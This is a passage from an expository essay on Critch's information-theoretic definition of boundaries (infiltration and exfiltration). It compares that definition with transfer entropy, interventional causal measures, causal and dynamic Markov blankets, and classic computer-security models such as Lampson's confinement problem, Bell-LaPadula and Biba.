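| 3 | 0.120 bits | 0.060 bits |
| 4 | 0.120 bits | 0.035 bits |
| 10 | 0.120 bits | 0.001 bits |

Summed over time, the whole-history version can never exceed one bit, because the pond has only ever held one bit. Infiltration sums to about 120 bits after 1,000 steps, so it cannot be a count of how much the cell has learned about the pond.

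The hole is as open at step 1,000 as it was at the start, but only infiltration stays constant. The whole-history version falls almost to zero because the observer has learned what comes through the hole. Infiltration is the smallest average KL error of a rule that uses only the present V, A and P, while the whole-history version is the smallest error of a rule that can also use a complete log of them. With a long enough log, a rule can describe a punctured cell almost as well as the noise permits without any reference to the pond. Critch's short history therefore seems the better choice for detecting a breach.

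The choice isn't clear-cut, though, because infiltration depends on how much the system itself remembers. If the cell kept all its past readings in V, infiltration through the same hole would shrink, just as the values in the right-hand column do.

The gap is zero if infiltration is zero, because the whole-history version must then be zero too. It is also zero if the environment has no memory, as in the original four-bit world, where past coins carry no information about the present one, or if the system's present state already contains everything its past could add. The notebook *Directed Information and Transfer Entropy* (2021) says that Marko's measure, which uses unlimited history, coincides with Schreiber's if the process is a Markov chain whose order is no greater than the length of history Schreiber's uses. This condition has to hold for the process being predicted. In the punctured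 cell, the world as a whole is Markov with one step of memory, but the gap is not zero.

### Records that leave things out

The inequality relied on S, P and E being the complete state of the world, which nobody can record. With a coarser record, the last terms of the two lines are no longer equal, and the difference becomes

infiltration − whole-history version = (what the past of S and P adds, given the present S and P) − (what the past of S, P and E adds, given the present S, P and E)

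The second bracket, which was zero for complete states, can now be positive, so the calculated infiltration may be too low as well as too high.

Measured infiltration is too high if the record of the viscera omits memory. Suppose somebody reads a letter, puts it in a drawer and acts on it a week later. The letter is still part of E, and it helps predict the action even given the person's present perceptions and the recorded part of their inner state. Measured infiltration is therefore positive, although the information in the letter entered through the eyes. Conditioning on last week's perceptions as well removes this error.

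It comes out too low if the leak is slow. Suppose the receptors are blind, the environment is a fresh coin at every step, and each coin takes two steps to soak through the cell wall. If the record doesn't include what is inside the wall, the present coin tells nothing about the next state of the viscera, and infiltration is zero. Extending the environment's history to two steps reveals the full bit. (So would counting the contents of the wall as part of the environment.)

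Schreiber takes the limit of infinite history for systems that are not Markov, and *Towards a Synergy-based Approach to Measuring Information Modification* recommends the same limit for the target's history, with some exceptions, before reading the result as a transfer. This is rarely possible with real data, and Schreiber warns that conditioning on many variables brings "immense numerical problems". Longer histories also do not fix a time step that is too long. When the intact four-bit world is recorded at every second step, the whole-history version gives the same one-bit false positive as infiltration does, because earlier records cannot predict a new coin flip.

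## Where observed dependence misreports causal influence

Infiltration measures dependence in what actually happens, but a breach concerns what would happen if somebody changed the environment. Infiltration is zero exactly when the environment has no direct effect on the viscera or the actions, provided that no relevant variable is left out, no variable affects another within a single time step, and every combination of values of V, A, P and E has positive probability.

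As shown earlier, infiltration is the average KL divergence between the true distribution T(y|z,e) and the blend M(y|z), where z stands for the present V, A and P. KL divergence is never negative, so infiltration is zero only if T equals M for every combination of z and e that occurs. If every combination occurs, zero infiltration means that T doesn't depend on e. If the variables are also complete and nothing acts within a step, T gives the result of intervening to set the variables, so changing E can't alter the system's next state while V, A and P stay fixed.

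Angelis, Quinzan and colleagues (2023) prove a similar equivalence for Granger causality in *Double Machine Learning Based Structure Identification from Temporal Data*. They assume that a series is a function of its causes plus independent noise, that no effect runs backwards in time, and that no cause acts on the series within the same time step.

If some combinations never occur, a leak can go undetected. But if the variables are complete and nothing acts within a step, positive infiltration still means a real effect, because T must differ between two environments that do occur.

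### A pond that rarely changes

In the original four-bit world, the environment is a fresh coin toss at every step. Suppose instead that it starts as a coin toss and then switches value with probability d per step. The other rules stay the same, and e is still the probability that the viscera read the environment directly.

Someone who knows P is wrong about the present environment with probability d, so V′ differs from P with probability de. For someone who also knows E, uncertainty remains only when E and P disagree, and it is then H(e). The difference is

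infiltration = H(de) − d·H(e)

At d = 0.5 this is the original formula. At e = 1, where the viscera always read the pond directly through the hole, it reduces to H(d). Infiltration through the same hole is then 0.081 bits for a pond that changes one step in a hundred, and zero for a pond that never changes.

At d = 0.01 an observer can still discover the hole, because the pond and the receptors differ in one step out of a hundred and the viscera follow the pond each time. Infiltration is correctly positive, and only its size is misleading. At d = 0 the pond and the receptors never differ, so a world with a wide-open hole and a world with an intact boundary produce the same histories, and no amount of observation can distinguish them. The rule that V′ copies P has zero description error in both.

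### Measuring by intervention

*Information Flows in Causal Networks* (Ay and Polani, 2006) gives an even smaller example. Two nodes start with opposite values, 0 and 1, and each copies the other at every step, so the values swap forever. An observer would see the same sequence if each node inverted its own value instead. Transfer entropy is zero in both cases, although the nodes exchange a bit at every step when they copy each other and nothing when they invert their own values.

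Their remedy takes its idea from tracing a river, where one adds a dye that doesn't occur in the water naturally and looks for it downstream. The counterpart for information is to set a variable by hand and see what responds. They define information flow as conditional mutual information with the observed conditions replaced by imposed ones. For a boundary, with D for KL divergence, it is

flow = Σ p(z) Σ p(e|do z) · D( T(·|z,e) ‖ Σ p(e′|do z) T(·|z,e′) )

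where the outer sums run over z and e, and the inner one over e′. In words, one imposes V, A and P, lets the environment take the values it would then take, and measures how much the system's next state varies with the environment. If the receiving node's present state is imposed, the flow is one bit between the nodes that copy each other and zero between those that invert themselves.

In Critch's setting, variables don't affect each other within a step, so intervening to set the present V, A and P doesn't change the present environment, and p(e|do z) = p(e). The intervention removes the usual correlation between the pond and the receptors. In the four-bit world, the flow is therefore H(e/2) − H(e)/2 for every value of d, which equals the infiltration through the same hole with a fresh coin flip at each step. At e = 1 the flow is one bit, even if the pond never changes.

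Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying causal influences*, intervene on the arrow instead of the variable. They treat an arrow as a wire, cut it, and feed the open end with random values drawn from the source's usual distribution. The strength of the arrow is the KL divergence between the original distribution and the one after the cut. If we treat V and A as one target, the strength of the arrow from the environment is

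strength = average of D( T(·|z,E) ‖ C(·|z) ), with C(y|z) = Σ p(e) T(y|z,e)

where the average runs over z and E as they naturally occur together. C is how the system would behave if its hole opened onto some other pond, picked at random.

C refers only to V, A and P, so it is a decision rule in Critch's sense, and the strength of the arrow is that rule's description error. The identity for description error then applies directly:

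strength = infiltration + distance of C from the best rule

Janzing and colleagues prove this decomposition and conclude that conditional mutual information underestimates causal strength. The two are equal if the environment is independent of V, A and P, as in the original four-bit world.

The table gives all three quantities in bits for a hole that is always open (e = 1) and for one that is open one time in ten (e = 0.1).

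| Chance per step that the pond changes (d) | Infiltration, e = 1 | Flow and strength, e = 1 | Infiltration, e = 0.1 | Flow, e = 0.1 | Strength, e = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.052 | 0.052 | 0.052 |
| 0.1 | 0.469 | 1 | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.070 |
| 0.01 | 0.081 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.052 | 0.074 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.052 | 0.074 |

The flow through the smaller hole stays the same as the pond becomes steadier, but the strength rises because it weights each combination by how often it occurs. In a steady pond, E and P nearly always agree. When they do, V′ is certain to equal P, but C gives that outcome a probability of only 95%. The flow seems the better choice for comparing two boundaries in different ponds.

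Janzing and colleagues object that the flow depends on how the causes of an effect came to match. Suppose the environment only copies the system's last action. If one imposes that action along with the present V, A and P, the environment can no longer vary, so the flow through an open hole is zero. The objection does not apply if one imposes only the present values. But it would rule out a version of the flow that imposes the system's whole past, as Ay and Polani do when they compare the flow with transfer entropy.

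In a noisy version of the copying example, each node copies the other with a small probability of error. Janzing and colleagues show that as this probability goes to zero, the transfer entropy goes to zero and the strength goes to one bit. With an error of 1%, the transfer entropy is 0.06 bits and the strength is 0.92 bits. Janzing and colleagues concede that the noiseless version is "somewhat unfair", since no observation could reveal the influence there. With a little noise, every combination of values occurs, so an observer with enough data could learn the mechanism and calculate the strength without intervening.

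### Transfer and effect in a cellular automaton

Lizier and Prokopenko (2008), in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, argue that transfer entropy measures how much a source helps predict a target, while information flow measures how much changing the source would change the target.

They compare the two on a cellular automaton, a row of cells that are each 0 or 1 and that update at every step based on their own state and those of their two neighbours. Their rule produces a repeating background crossed by moving patterns called gliders. In the background, a cell's own past predicts its future almost perfectly, so the transfer entropy nearly vanishes. But changing a neighbour would change the cell, and the flow is about as high there as in the gliders. A background cell is like viscera that take input from an unchanging pond. The transfer entropy is high only in the gliders,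 which is why they think it better matches what people usually mean by information transfer.

Their results also show that the length of history used matters. The average flow one cell to the right was 0.523 bits per step. Transfer entropy conditioned on the other neighbour was 0.521 bits with one step of the target cell's own history, but only 0.193 bits with sixteen. They advise anyone who can't intervene to condition only on the target's other causes and on the past states of the target that directly affect it. In a world that is a Markov chain, Critch's formula does this, so infiltration is a reasonable substitute for the flow when no experiment is possible.

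Transfer entropy fails as a substitute for a measure of causal influence if a crucial combination of conditions is never observed. Lizier and Prokopenko give the example of a short circuit that starts a fire only if there is inflammable material nearby. If nobody ever observes the short circuit next to such material without another trigger also being present, transfer entropy cannot link the short circuit to the fire.

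### A cause missing from the record

Suppose a bacterium divides and both daughters inherit the same long random string of bits. Each reads one bit per step into its interior. One daughter is the system, and the other, which runs one bit ahead, is the recorded environment. The environment's present bit then predicts the system's next bit perfectly, while the recorded V, A and P don't help predict it, so infiltration is one bit per step. Yet nothing passes between the cells. Changing the second daughter's bit would leave the first daughter unchanged, so the true flow is zero.

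The string is the error, because it belongs to the viscera and the record omits it. Once V includes it, infiltration falls to zero. In Critch's definition V, A, P and E together make up the whole world, so every hidden cause has to belong to one of them:

- If it belongs to the system's own state, like the inherited string, recording it removes the apparent leak.
- If it belongs to the environment and acts directly on the inside, as when sunlight heats both the pond and the cell, the leak is real. The record only blames the water for what the sun does.
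- If it arrives through a sense that the record omits, it is ordinary perception.

Statisticians call the assumption that no common cause is missing "causal sufficiency". *Causal Lag Structure Discovery in Confounded Time Series via Orthogonalized Adaptive Estimation* (2026) describes it as the assumption that connects Granger causality, which concerns prediction, to claims about mechanism. Omitting a step in the middle of a causal chain doesn't violate this assumption. The influence from one end to the other is still real, but calling it direct would be a mistake. That mistake is serious for a boundary, because a direct influence breaches it, while an indirect influence through P is permitted.

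A hidden cause can also distort the apparent timing of a real influence. In one example in *Towards a robust approach to infer causality in molecular systems* (2025), X affects Y, and an unobserved third variable drives both. Transfer entropy correctly suggested a one-way influence from X to Y, but over much longer delays than those at which changing X affects Y. The dependence at the longer delays came from the third variable.

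### Influence within a step

If one fresh coin sets both V′ and E′ at every step, infiltration and exfiltration are both zero. Two other worlds produce the same histories. In one, the pond takes a random new state and sets the interior to match within the same step. In the other, the interior does this to the pond. One bit crosses the boundary per step in each of these worlds, but both formulas still give zero because they only relate the present state of one side to the next state of the other.

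Angelis and colleagues write that causes cannot be learned from observation alone when effects can occur within a step. They mention one exception, jointly Gaussian variables with linear effects. Intervention separates the three worlds, since setting E′ by hand changes V′ only if the pond forces the interior. The flow defined above doesn't separate them, because it starts from the present environment. One would have to apply it to a diagram with an arrow from E′ to V′, where the flow is one bit for the pond that forces the interior and zero in the other two worlds. Recording the world at half-steps would also work for this pond, because its influence would then take a full step and become ordinary infiltration.

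### Flips that belong to both sides

Now suppose the hole flips the interior instead of overwriting it. The viscera change when the environment is 1 and stay the same when it is 0, so V′ is the exclusive or (XOR) of V and E. The environment is again a fresh coin flip. Someone who knows both V and E can predict V′ exactly, but someone who knows only V can't predict it at all, so infiltration is one bit. Without conditioning on V, however, the mutual information between E and V′ is zero bits.

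In *Information Flows?*, Ryan James, Nix Barnett and James Crutchfield use the same arrangement to argue against treating transfer entropy as a flow. The usual calculation starts with the target's past, which predicts nothing by itself, and so credits the whole bit to the source. Starting with the source, which also predicts nothing by itself, would credit the bit to the target's past instead. They conclude that the bit belongs to the two together. Conditioning on a variable removes the information that both predictors provide and adds the information that only their combination provides, which is called synergy, so it doesn't simply subtract the variable's influence, as people often assume. They suggest that only the information a source uniquely provides should count as flow, though they accept that there is no agreed way to measure this.

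They also conjecture that Ay and Polani's flow has the same flaw, and the XOR world supports this. There, the flow from E to V′ is one bit if one imposes V and zero if one imposes nothing, while the strength of the arrow is one bit.

Whether this is a flaw depends on the purpose. An intruder who sets E without knowing V can't steer the cell, because the interior is equally likely to end up in either state, but an intruder who also knows V can choose the outcome exactly. If a hole instead overwrites the interior, so that V′ = E, the intruder has complete control without knowing V. Infiltration is one bit in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish disturbing a system from controlling it. But it does correctly detect that the environment changes the inside directly, as a definition of a breach must.

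*Higher order definition of causality by optimally conditioned transfer entropy* (2024) proposes a stricter definition, under which a variable has a direct causal effect only if perturbing it changes the target no matter which of the other variables, if any, are held fixed. The XOR hole flips the cell's interior at half of all steps, but it has no direct effect under this definition, because perturbing E changes the distribution of V′ only when V is held fixed.

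Experiments can also miss causal influence when they measure only average effects. *Building causation links in stochastic nonlinear systems from data* (2025) defines interventional causality by whether a nudge to one variable changes another on average. In the XOR world the average change is zero, because flipping E turns as many zeros into ones as ones into zeros. Janzing and colleagues reject average effects as a measure of causal strength for this reason.

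The second example in the paper by James and colleagues can be adapted to a cell. Suppose the cell's interior changes when exactly one of two chemicals is in the water, and not otherwise, and each chemical is present half the time, independently of the other. Infiltration from the whole environment is one bit, but each chemical alone provides zero bits about the interior. An analyst who tested the chemicals one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither affects the interior.

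Correlations between the parts of a system can reverse the measured relationship between synergy and coupling. *Simple physical systems as a reference for multivariate information dynamics* (2025) studied simulated random walkers that pull on one another. One common measure of synergy fell as the pull became stronger, because the walkers' positions already depended on each other. When the researchers intervened to remove that dependence, synergy rose with the strength of the pull.

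### Which histories count?

With the hole fully open, infiltration in the four-bit world ranges from zero to one bit depending on d, which is a property of the pond, not the cell. More generally, infiltration is an average over φ, Critch's distribution over histories of the world, which depends on the starting states as well as on the transition function T. The starting states soon stop mattering if T is noisy enough, but they matter forever in a deterministic world. If such a world has only one possible starting state, nothing in it is uncertain, so infiltration and exfiltration are zero however one divides the world into V, A, P and E.

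One critic has argued from this that φ is ambiguous, using the example of Lenia, a smooth, deterministic relative of the Game of Life in which some patterns hold their shape as they glide along. A robust glider seems to have a boundary because it would survive many events, such as being shot at. But if φ contains only worlds where a single glider crosses empty space, with a random starting point and direction, those worlds are so simple that many ways of dividing them up would have low infiltration and exfiltration. Some of these divisions would have nothing to do with the glider, a result the critic calls accidental boundary-ness.

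Adding bullets and other patterns to φ probably rules out these accidental boundaries, but somebody has to decide which patterns to add. Some histories seem wrong to include, such as those whose starting state is arranged so precisely that everything decays into noise. A simulated world has no single true φ, but the critic allows that the physical world may have one that all observers could come to agree on. If it does, Critch's definition is already causal in a weak sense, because a distribution over complete histories includes everything that nature does to the system.

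The critic proposes starting from the stable mechanisms in a world, such as a gun that fires in random directions or a scarce supply of food, and letting these determine which histories are realistic. One would then look for boundaries by intervening on the mechanisms. For example, a rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly looks as if it is trying to block the pipe, but it does not adjust when someone changes the pipe's width. A living system would often adapt to such a change.

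The interventional measures only partly remove the dependence on φ. The flow no longer depends on how often the environment changes, and the strength depends on it less than infiltration does, but both still depend on p(e), the probability of each state of the environment. If the pond is always acid, flow and strength are zero no matter how large the hole is. Ay and Polani state that zero flow implies causal independence if every imposed state has positive probability, but every state of the source must also have positive probability.

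One could instead use channel capacity, the largest mutual information that any distribution of inputs can produce. Janzing and colleagues call this potential influence, and prefer factual influence because the effects of rare inputs are hard to estimate. For boundaries, potential influence seems closer to the question, since a cell can have a hole even if the pond around it never changes. The hole with e = 0.1 has a capacity of 0.055 bits for any given perception, whatever the value of φ. But capacity counts every possible intervention on the environment, including boiling the pond, which would breach any cell, so one still has to specify which interventions count.

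*Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) treats an agent and its environment as two interacting systems chosen by the observer, perturbs each at random, and measures how the other responds. Its experimental specification explicitly includes the boundary, the set of interventions, the scale of observation and the time horizon, so two researchers with different specifications can get different results without either being wrong. This falls short of the agreement between very different agents that Critch hoped for.

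*Discovering What You Can Control* (2026) uses interventions for the narrower task of finding which of an artificial agent's observations its actions can affect. The method overrides the agent's actions and checks which observations change in response, which filters out observations that merely vary alongside the agent. It does not detect outside influences leaking into the agent. It also assumes that the causal structure stays fixed during the test and that someone can safely override the actions, which is easier in simulation than with a physical robot.

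The software toolbox *TranCIT* (2025) includes a version of Janzing's causal strength for systems whose behaviour changes over time. It estimates the strength at each moment, so a brief breach need not disappear into a long average. The estimate relies on a fitted linear model in which each variable depends on past values of itself and the others, so the intervention is simulated in the model rather than performed on the real system. If the model omits a cause, that error carries over into the calculated strength.

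There is also no consensus on a single measure. Smirnov derives eleven measures of directed influence, including transfer entropy and Ay and Polani's flow, within one framework that builds from the simplest causal effects to more complex ones. Janzing and colleagues say that the right measure may depend strongly on its purpose.

Angelis and colleagues point out that trials on patients may be unethical, which is one reason researchers rely on observation. Testing a person's boundary by intervention is ethically worse, because a test that finds a leak also breaches the boundary. To confirm a leak this way, researchers must hold the person's perceptions and actions fixed, change something outside, and see whether the change gets in.

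## Which variables form the boundary, and agents that move

Every measure so far requires a world already divided into viscera, active boundary, passive boundary and environment. The four-bit example specifies this division, but for a bacterium in a real pond the division has to be found, and the bacterium may have moved a second later. One argument holds that no Markov blanket can follow an agent that moves.

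### The grasshopper

Abram Demski (2023), in *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*, published the argument and credited it to Sam Eisenstat, another researcher. It has three premises:

1. A model of the physical world is a causal diagram whose variables describe small regions of space at particular moments.
2. A Markov blanket is a set of these variables. It is a fact about the diagram and its probabilities, so it is the same set whichever history occurs.
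3. An agent responds to what it meets, so it occupies different regions in different histories.

So no fixed set of variables contains all of the agent and nothing else. A blanket could surround something that stays still or moves predictably, but almost nothing people call an agent does either.

*Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski*, a summary that Demski commented on in draft, illustrates this with a grasshopper that hops left or right depending on what it senses. Suppose a noise is equally likely to send it either way. If the inside of the blanket includes only the left landing spot, it contains air instead of the grasshopper half the time. If it includes both spots, it always contains the grasshopper but also some air. If it includes neither, it loses the grasshopper at the first hop.

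Demski argues that the blanket can't be defined by following the path the grasshopper took, because a blanket describes what can be learned about some variables from others before their values are known. Once the whole history is known, there is nothing left to learn, so every set of variables is trivially a blanket. The only solution he saw was a diagram with a single node for the agent at each moment, wherever it is, but drawing that diagram requires having already found the agent.

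### Variables that move with the agent

John Wentworth, who also works on the theory of agents, replied that the argument's notion of a blanket is too narrow because it assumes a "structural" blanket, a set of nodes that cuts the diagram in two. A blanket can be any random variable that makes one group of variables independent of another. The temperature of the grasshopper's surface is such a variable. It has a value in every history, although it describes the left landing spot in some histories and the right in others.

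Demski accepted this and marked his post "no longer endorsed". He later explained that the argument had needlessly assumed that a blanket must relate simply to a causal model. Wentworth then raised the objection he had expected from Demski, that anyone who knows which function of the variables is the blanket presumably knows where the agent is. Demski disagreed, arguing that one can know that skin temperature, lighting and so on add up to a blanket without knowing where the skin is.

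Critch's definition allows for agents that move, as another commenter pointed out. V, A, P and E are functions of the complete state W, so they can correspond to different regions as the state changes. The boundary variable could include a list of zeros and ones that marks the regions it currently occupies.

To see how much this matters, put the intact four-bit system on a track with two places, left and right. It carries V, A and P with it, and it switches places whenever A is 1. Otherwise the rules are unchanged: P′ = E, V′ = P, A′ = V, and E is a fresh coin toss at each step. The system's position counts as part of the environment. An observer can define the variables in two ways:

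| What V, A and P refer to | Infiltration | Exfiltration |
|---|---|---|
| The system's own bits, wherever it is | 0 | 0 |
| Whatever is at the left place, or "air" if it is empty | 1 bit | 0.25 bits |

In the bottom row, everything at the right place belongs to the environment. Half the time the system is there and the left place holds air. The system then has an even chance of arriving at the next step, with any of four combinations of V′ and A′. This leaves 2 bits of uncertainty about the left place's next state, all of which is removed by knowing the environment. When the system starts at the left, V, A and P predict the next state there exactly, so infiltration averages 1 bit. Exfiltration occurs when the system leaves, because it takes its old V with it as its new A. The system itself never leaks, but each arrival counts as a large infiltration because the observer's variables are fixed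 in place.

Demski's remaining worry is about causation. His post was aimed mainly at Critch, who needs the blanket to have causal properties in order to speak of inputs and outputs. A variable that is only a function of the physical state may lack these properties. Suppose P is the light reaching the grasshopper's eye. Switching on a lamp and carrying the grasshopper to a brighter spot would both change P, but with different consequences. Since do(P = bright) could mean either intervention, the interventional measures of the previous section have no definite value.

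A commenter on Demski's post suggested recovering causation by abstracting causal models. This requires a second, coarser causal model and a map from the detailed states to the coarse ones. The map must also match interventions, so that changing the detailed world and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then making the corresponding change in the coarse model. The two-place world passes this test if setting P means locating the system, wherever it is, and changing its own perception bit. Carrying the grasshopper doesn't count as setting P alone, because it also changes the position, which belongs to E. The commenter only sketched the idea, and finding such a map for a real organism would probably take most of the effort.

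In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, which Demski cites, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues criticise Friston's followers for a related mistake. They distinguish "Pearl blankets", which are properties of a scientist's model, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be physical boundaries in the world, and argue that the mathematics of Pearl blankets can't establish Friston blankets without further metaphysical assumptions. Critch's W is meant to be the world itself, not a model of it. But an observer chooses the functions that extract V, A, P and E from W, and in the two-place world that choice alone determines whether there is a leak.

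### Sorting the boundary into actions and perceptions

After finding the boundary, Critch still has to divide it into A and P. Garrabrant, who otherwise praised the definition, objected to how Critch divides it. Garrabrant would let A be the smallest part of the boundary that contains all information flow from the viscera, and P the smallest part that contains all information flow from the environment. Together, A and P would cover the boundary, but they could overlap.

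Critch replied that his wording already allows for mixed control. To sort the features, he suggested the Shapley value, a game-theory rule for dividing a joint result among its contributors. It averages what each contributor adds over every order in which they could join. With only V and E as contributors, V's share is the average of what V explains alone and what V adds once E is known.

Critch doesn't specify what is to be divided. If it is the mutual information with the feature's next value, and V and E are independent fair coins, the shares in bits are:

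| How the boundary feature behaves | V's share | E's share | Infiltration if placed in A | Exfiltration if placed in P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always copies V | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Copies V three times in four, otherwise E | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.55 |
| Records whether V and E differ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |

For a single feature, the rule always gives the placement with the smaller leak. Let v(V) be the information that V alone gives about the feature, v(E) what E alone gives, and v(V,E) what both give together. V's share minus E's share is v(V) − v(E). Placing the feature in A causes infiltration of v(V,E) − v(V), while placing it in P causes exfiltration of v(V,E) − v(E). That exfiltration minus that infiltration is also v(V) − v(E). So Shapley sorting is a reasonable choice for Critch's purpose, at least when features are considered one at a time.

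Garrabrant admitted that he had been answering an old draft and that one can get a clean split by definition. But he still doubted that the categories are natural, since some features will seem to be controlled by both sides or by neither. The bottom row supports this doubt, because a feature that records whether V and E differ leaks a full bit whichever category one puts it in.

Garrabrant also objected to treating the viscera, boundary and environment as physical nodes, and would rather describe them as features of the world. His own theory, Finite Factored Sets, derives something like causal order from the ways a set of possibilities factors into features, but he conceded that it can't yet express the direction of information flow. He also thinks that time and boundaries are both mostly about one thing screening off another, so a theory of boundaries shouldn't assume a system that persists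 along a single line of time steps. He added that in calling the model "wrong" he meant only that he wished it were slightly different. Critch's replies dealt with the division into viscera, boundary and environment.

The objection about time has some merit, because the length of a time step determined whether the intact four-bit world leaked. The objection about nodes is weaker, because V, A, P and E are already features.

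### Causal blankets

*Causal blankets* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020) computes the boundary from two processes, X for the agent and Y for its surroundings, rather than testing whether a proposed boundary screens off the inside. It treats two past histories of X as equivalent if both give the same predictions for the next step of Y, whatever Y's own past has been. The active variable records only which class X's history falls into, so it keeps only the differences in X's past that affect predictions of Y's next step. The sensory variable is constructed in the same way, by sorting Y's histories according to what they predict about X. The active and sensory variables together form the causal blanket.

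Every pair of processes provably has a causal blanket, and it is unique apart from relabelling. The processes need not be Markov or in a steady state. The blanket carries all the transfer entropy in both directions, so none is left to count as a leak.

The four-bit world shows a drawback of this guarantee. Let X be V and A together, and Y be P and E together. With an intact boundary, the sensory variable is P. With a leak probability of 0.1, the four combinations of P and E give four different probabilities that V′ is 1 (0, 0.1, 0.9 and 1), so the sensory variable consists of both P and E. With the hole fully open, it is E alone. (The active variable is constant throughout, since nothing outside responds to the system.) The causal blanket therefore counts input through the needle as sensory. The size of the sensory variable doesn't distinguish the intact cell from the wide-open one, since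 it is one bit in both cases.

The same trick works on Critch's formulas. If an analyst counts the environment's coin as part of P, infiltration falls to zero regardless of any hole in the boundary. Critch says that P contains features controlled mainly from outside, and the coin fits that description. Detecting a breach therefore requires a reason, independent of the information flow, for including the receptors in P and excluding the needle.

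Rosas and colleagues developed their blankets partly because of a flaw in the usual kind, which requires the inside and outside to be independent given the boundary's state at the same instant. By the data processing inequality, the inside then can't share more information with the outside than it shares with the present boundary, which rules out memory. Suppose someone sees whether a lamp at home is on, walks away and remembers it, and nobody touches the lamp. If the lamp was equally likely to be on or off, the memory and the lamp share one bit, but the person's present perceptions and actions carry no information about either. By the same-instant requirement, the person has no blanket, even though no information has bypassed the boundary.

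They credit Nathaniel Virgo with noticing the problem. In *Embracing sensorimotor history*, Virgo, Rosas and Biehl (2022) argue that there is rarely reason to expect independence given the present sensory and motor states, but that under mild assumptions it holds given their whole history. In the lamp example, the history includes what the person saw when they looked, so given that history, the memory provides no further information about the lamp.

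A researcher writing as Dalcy has pointed out that the complaint may not apply to Critch, whose conditions link one time step to the next. The lamp example supports this, because infiltration and exfiltration are both zero. The memory at the next step copies the present memory, so once V is known the lamp adds no information about the next memory. Likewise, the lamp's next state copies its present one. Critch's formulas therefore allow inside and outside to share any amount of information, as long as none of it is crossing the boundary now. Dalcy leaves open whether one could construct Critch's variables by sorting histories as Rosas and colleagues do.

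Their method also measures the dependence between X and Y within a single step that Critch's formulas miss. The synergistic coefficient is the logarithm of the ratio of the joint probability of the next states of X and Y to the product of their separate probabilities, given the pasts of both. If the coefficient is always zero, the causal blanket makes the complete histories of X and Y independent. If it is large, Rosas and colleagues conclude that perception and action describe the system poorly, although recording the system too rarely can also produce a large value.

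Causal blankets don't help find the grasshopper, however, because the method requires someone to say which process is the agent and which is everything else.

### Searching for the agent

Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, try to find the boundary automatically. They label each small element of a system as internal, boundary or environment, and let the labels change over time. An element must belong to the boundary before it can pass from inside to outside. Because the labels can change, the boundary can travel with a flame as it burns new material.

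Letting blankets move makes them much too common, since every element at every moment has a blanket of its own. Even when blankets are fixed, finding them is NP-hard, so no known method solves all large cases efficiently. Beck and Ramstead therefore prefer the labels that give the simplest account of the whole system, a principle that isn't part of the definition of a blanket. Their program fits a small set of variables to each side, runs at least ten times, and keeps the run that scores best at explaining the data without excess complexity.

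One test of the new program used a simulated Newton's cradle, the desk toy in which a swinging ball knocks another out of the far end of a row. An older method with fixed blankets always picked out the middle ball. The new program most often labelled whichever balls were moving as the object, so the object changed balls at each collision. Its next most common answer treated the stationary balls as the boundary between a ball on the left and a ball on the right. Both answers make sense to a human observer, but they put the boundary in different places.

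With a burning fuse, the best-scoring runs labelled the flame as the object and its front and back edges as the boundary. Runs that instead chose the burnt stretch behind the flame scored worse. The hardest test was a simulated cell that assembles itself from a soup of particles. The program was allowed up to eleven objects and found five: the disordered soup, a simple membrane, a more complex membrane, a loose nucleus and a tight one. Several of these are stages of the same part. Protecting the cell would still require knowing that the simple membrane and the complex one it grows into belong to the same individual.

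## Confidentiality, integrity and noninterference in computer security

Engineers of secure computers seldom need to find a boundary because they define it themselves. They list the users and programs, decide who may influence whom, and check that the machine allows no other influence. Their theory of information flow across a boundary is about half a century older than Critch's.

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how to run a program so that it can pass information only to its caller. For example, a customer might give financial records to a tax program owned by someone else. The program needs the records, but its owner shouldn't get them. Lampson described three kinds of leak. The program can write to storage that another program reads, or hide information in a legitimate output such as the bill. It can also use a covert channel, which isn't meant for communication,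 such as by keeping the processor busy or idle in a pattern that another program can time. (Later writers also count hidden uses of storage as covert channels.) Lampson thought one would have to list and block every possible leak, and he doubted that any rigorous method could find them all even in a moderately complex system.

If the customer's records are the viscera, Lampson's problem is exfiltration, and the bill is part of the active boundary. Lampson's difficulty in listing every way a program can leak information is one reason to define a leak by its effect, as noninterference and Critch's formulas do, rather than by its mechanism.

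### Secrets and contamination

The first influential models regulated a mechanism, namely who may read and write which files. Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, set out to define "security" and "compromise" precisely. Their model assigns a level, such as "secret", to every file and every user. As Rushby (1992) explains in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, users may read only files at or below their own level and alter only files at or above it. Information can therefore move up the levels but never down.

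These rules protect confidentiality. Kenneth Biba's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977) reversed them to protect integrity. Levels stand for trustworthiness, and under the strictest of his three policies, users may read only data at least as trustworthy as they are and alter only data no more trustworthy than they are. Another policy lets users read anything but lowers their level to that of the least trustworthy data they have read.

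| What is lost | Direction of the flow | Critch's measure | Rules against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | From inside to outside | Exfiltration | Bell and LaPadula |
| Integrity | From outside to inside | Infiltration | Biba |

Integrity is not an exact mirror image of confidentiality. Purdue University's *Integrity*, a set of lecture notes, points out that a program can't leak a secret it has never read, but it can produce bad data without reading any. A cell whose genes mutate by chance, with nothing coming in, has lost integrity in this sense. Its infiltration is still zero, because infiltration measures only damage that depends on the outside.

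If a system's inside is secret and trusted and its surroundings are neither, Bell and LaPadula's rules stop all information from leaving, and Biba's strict rules stop any from entering. Under both sets of rules, the system can neither perceive nor act, so a theory of living boundaries needs some way to allow exceptions.

The rules also miss some leaks. Rushby notes that two of the operations Bell and LaPadula proposed for a real operating system let information escape, because their model doesn't count the access tables as files and so doesn't control the flow of information through them. He also notes that one can swap the meanings of "read" and "alter" and still satisfy the rules as written, since the model doesn't define either word.

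### Noninterference

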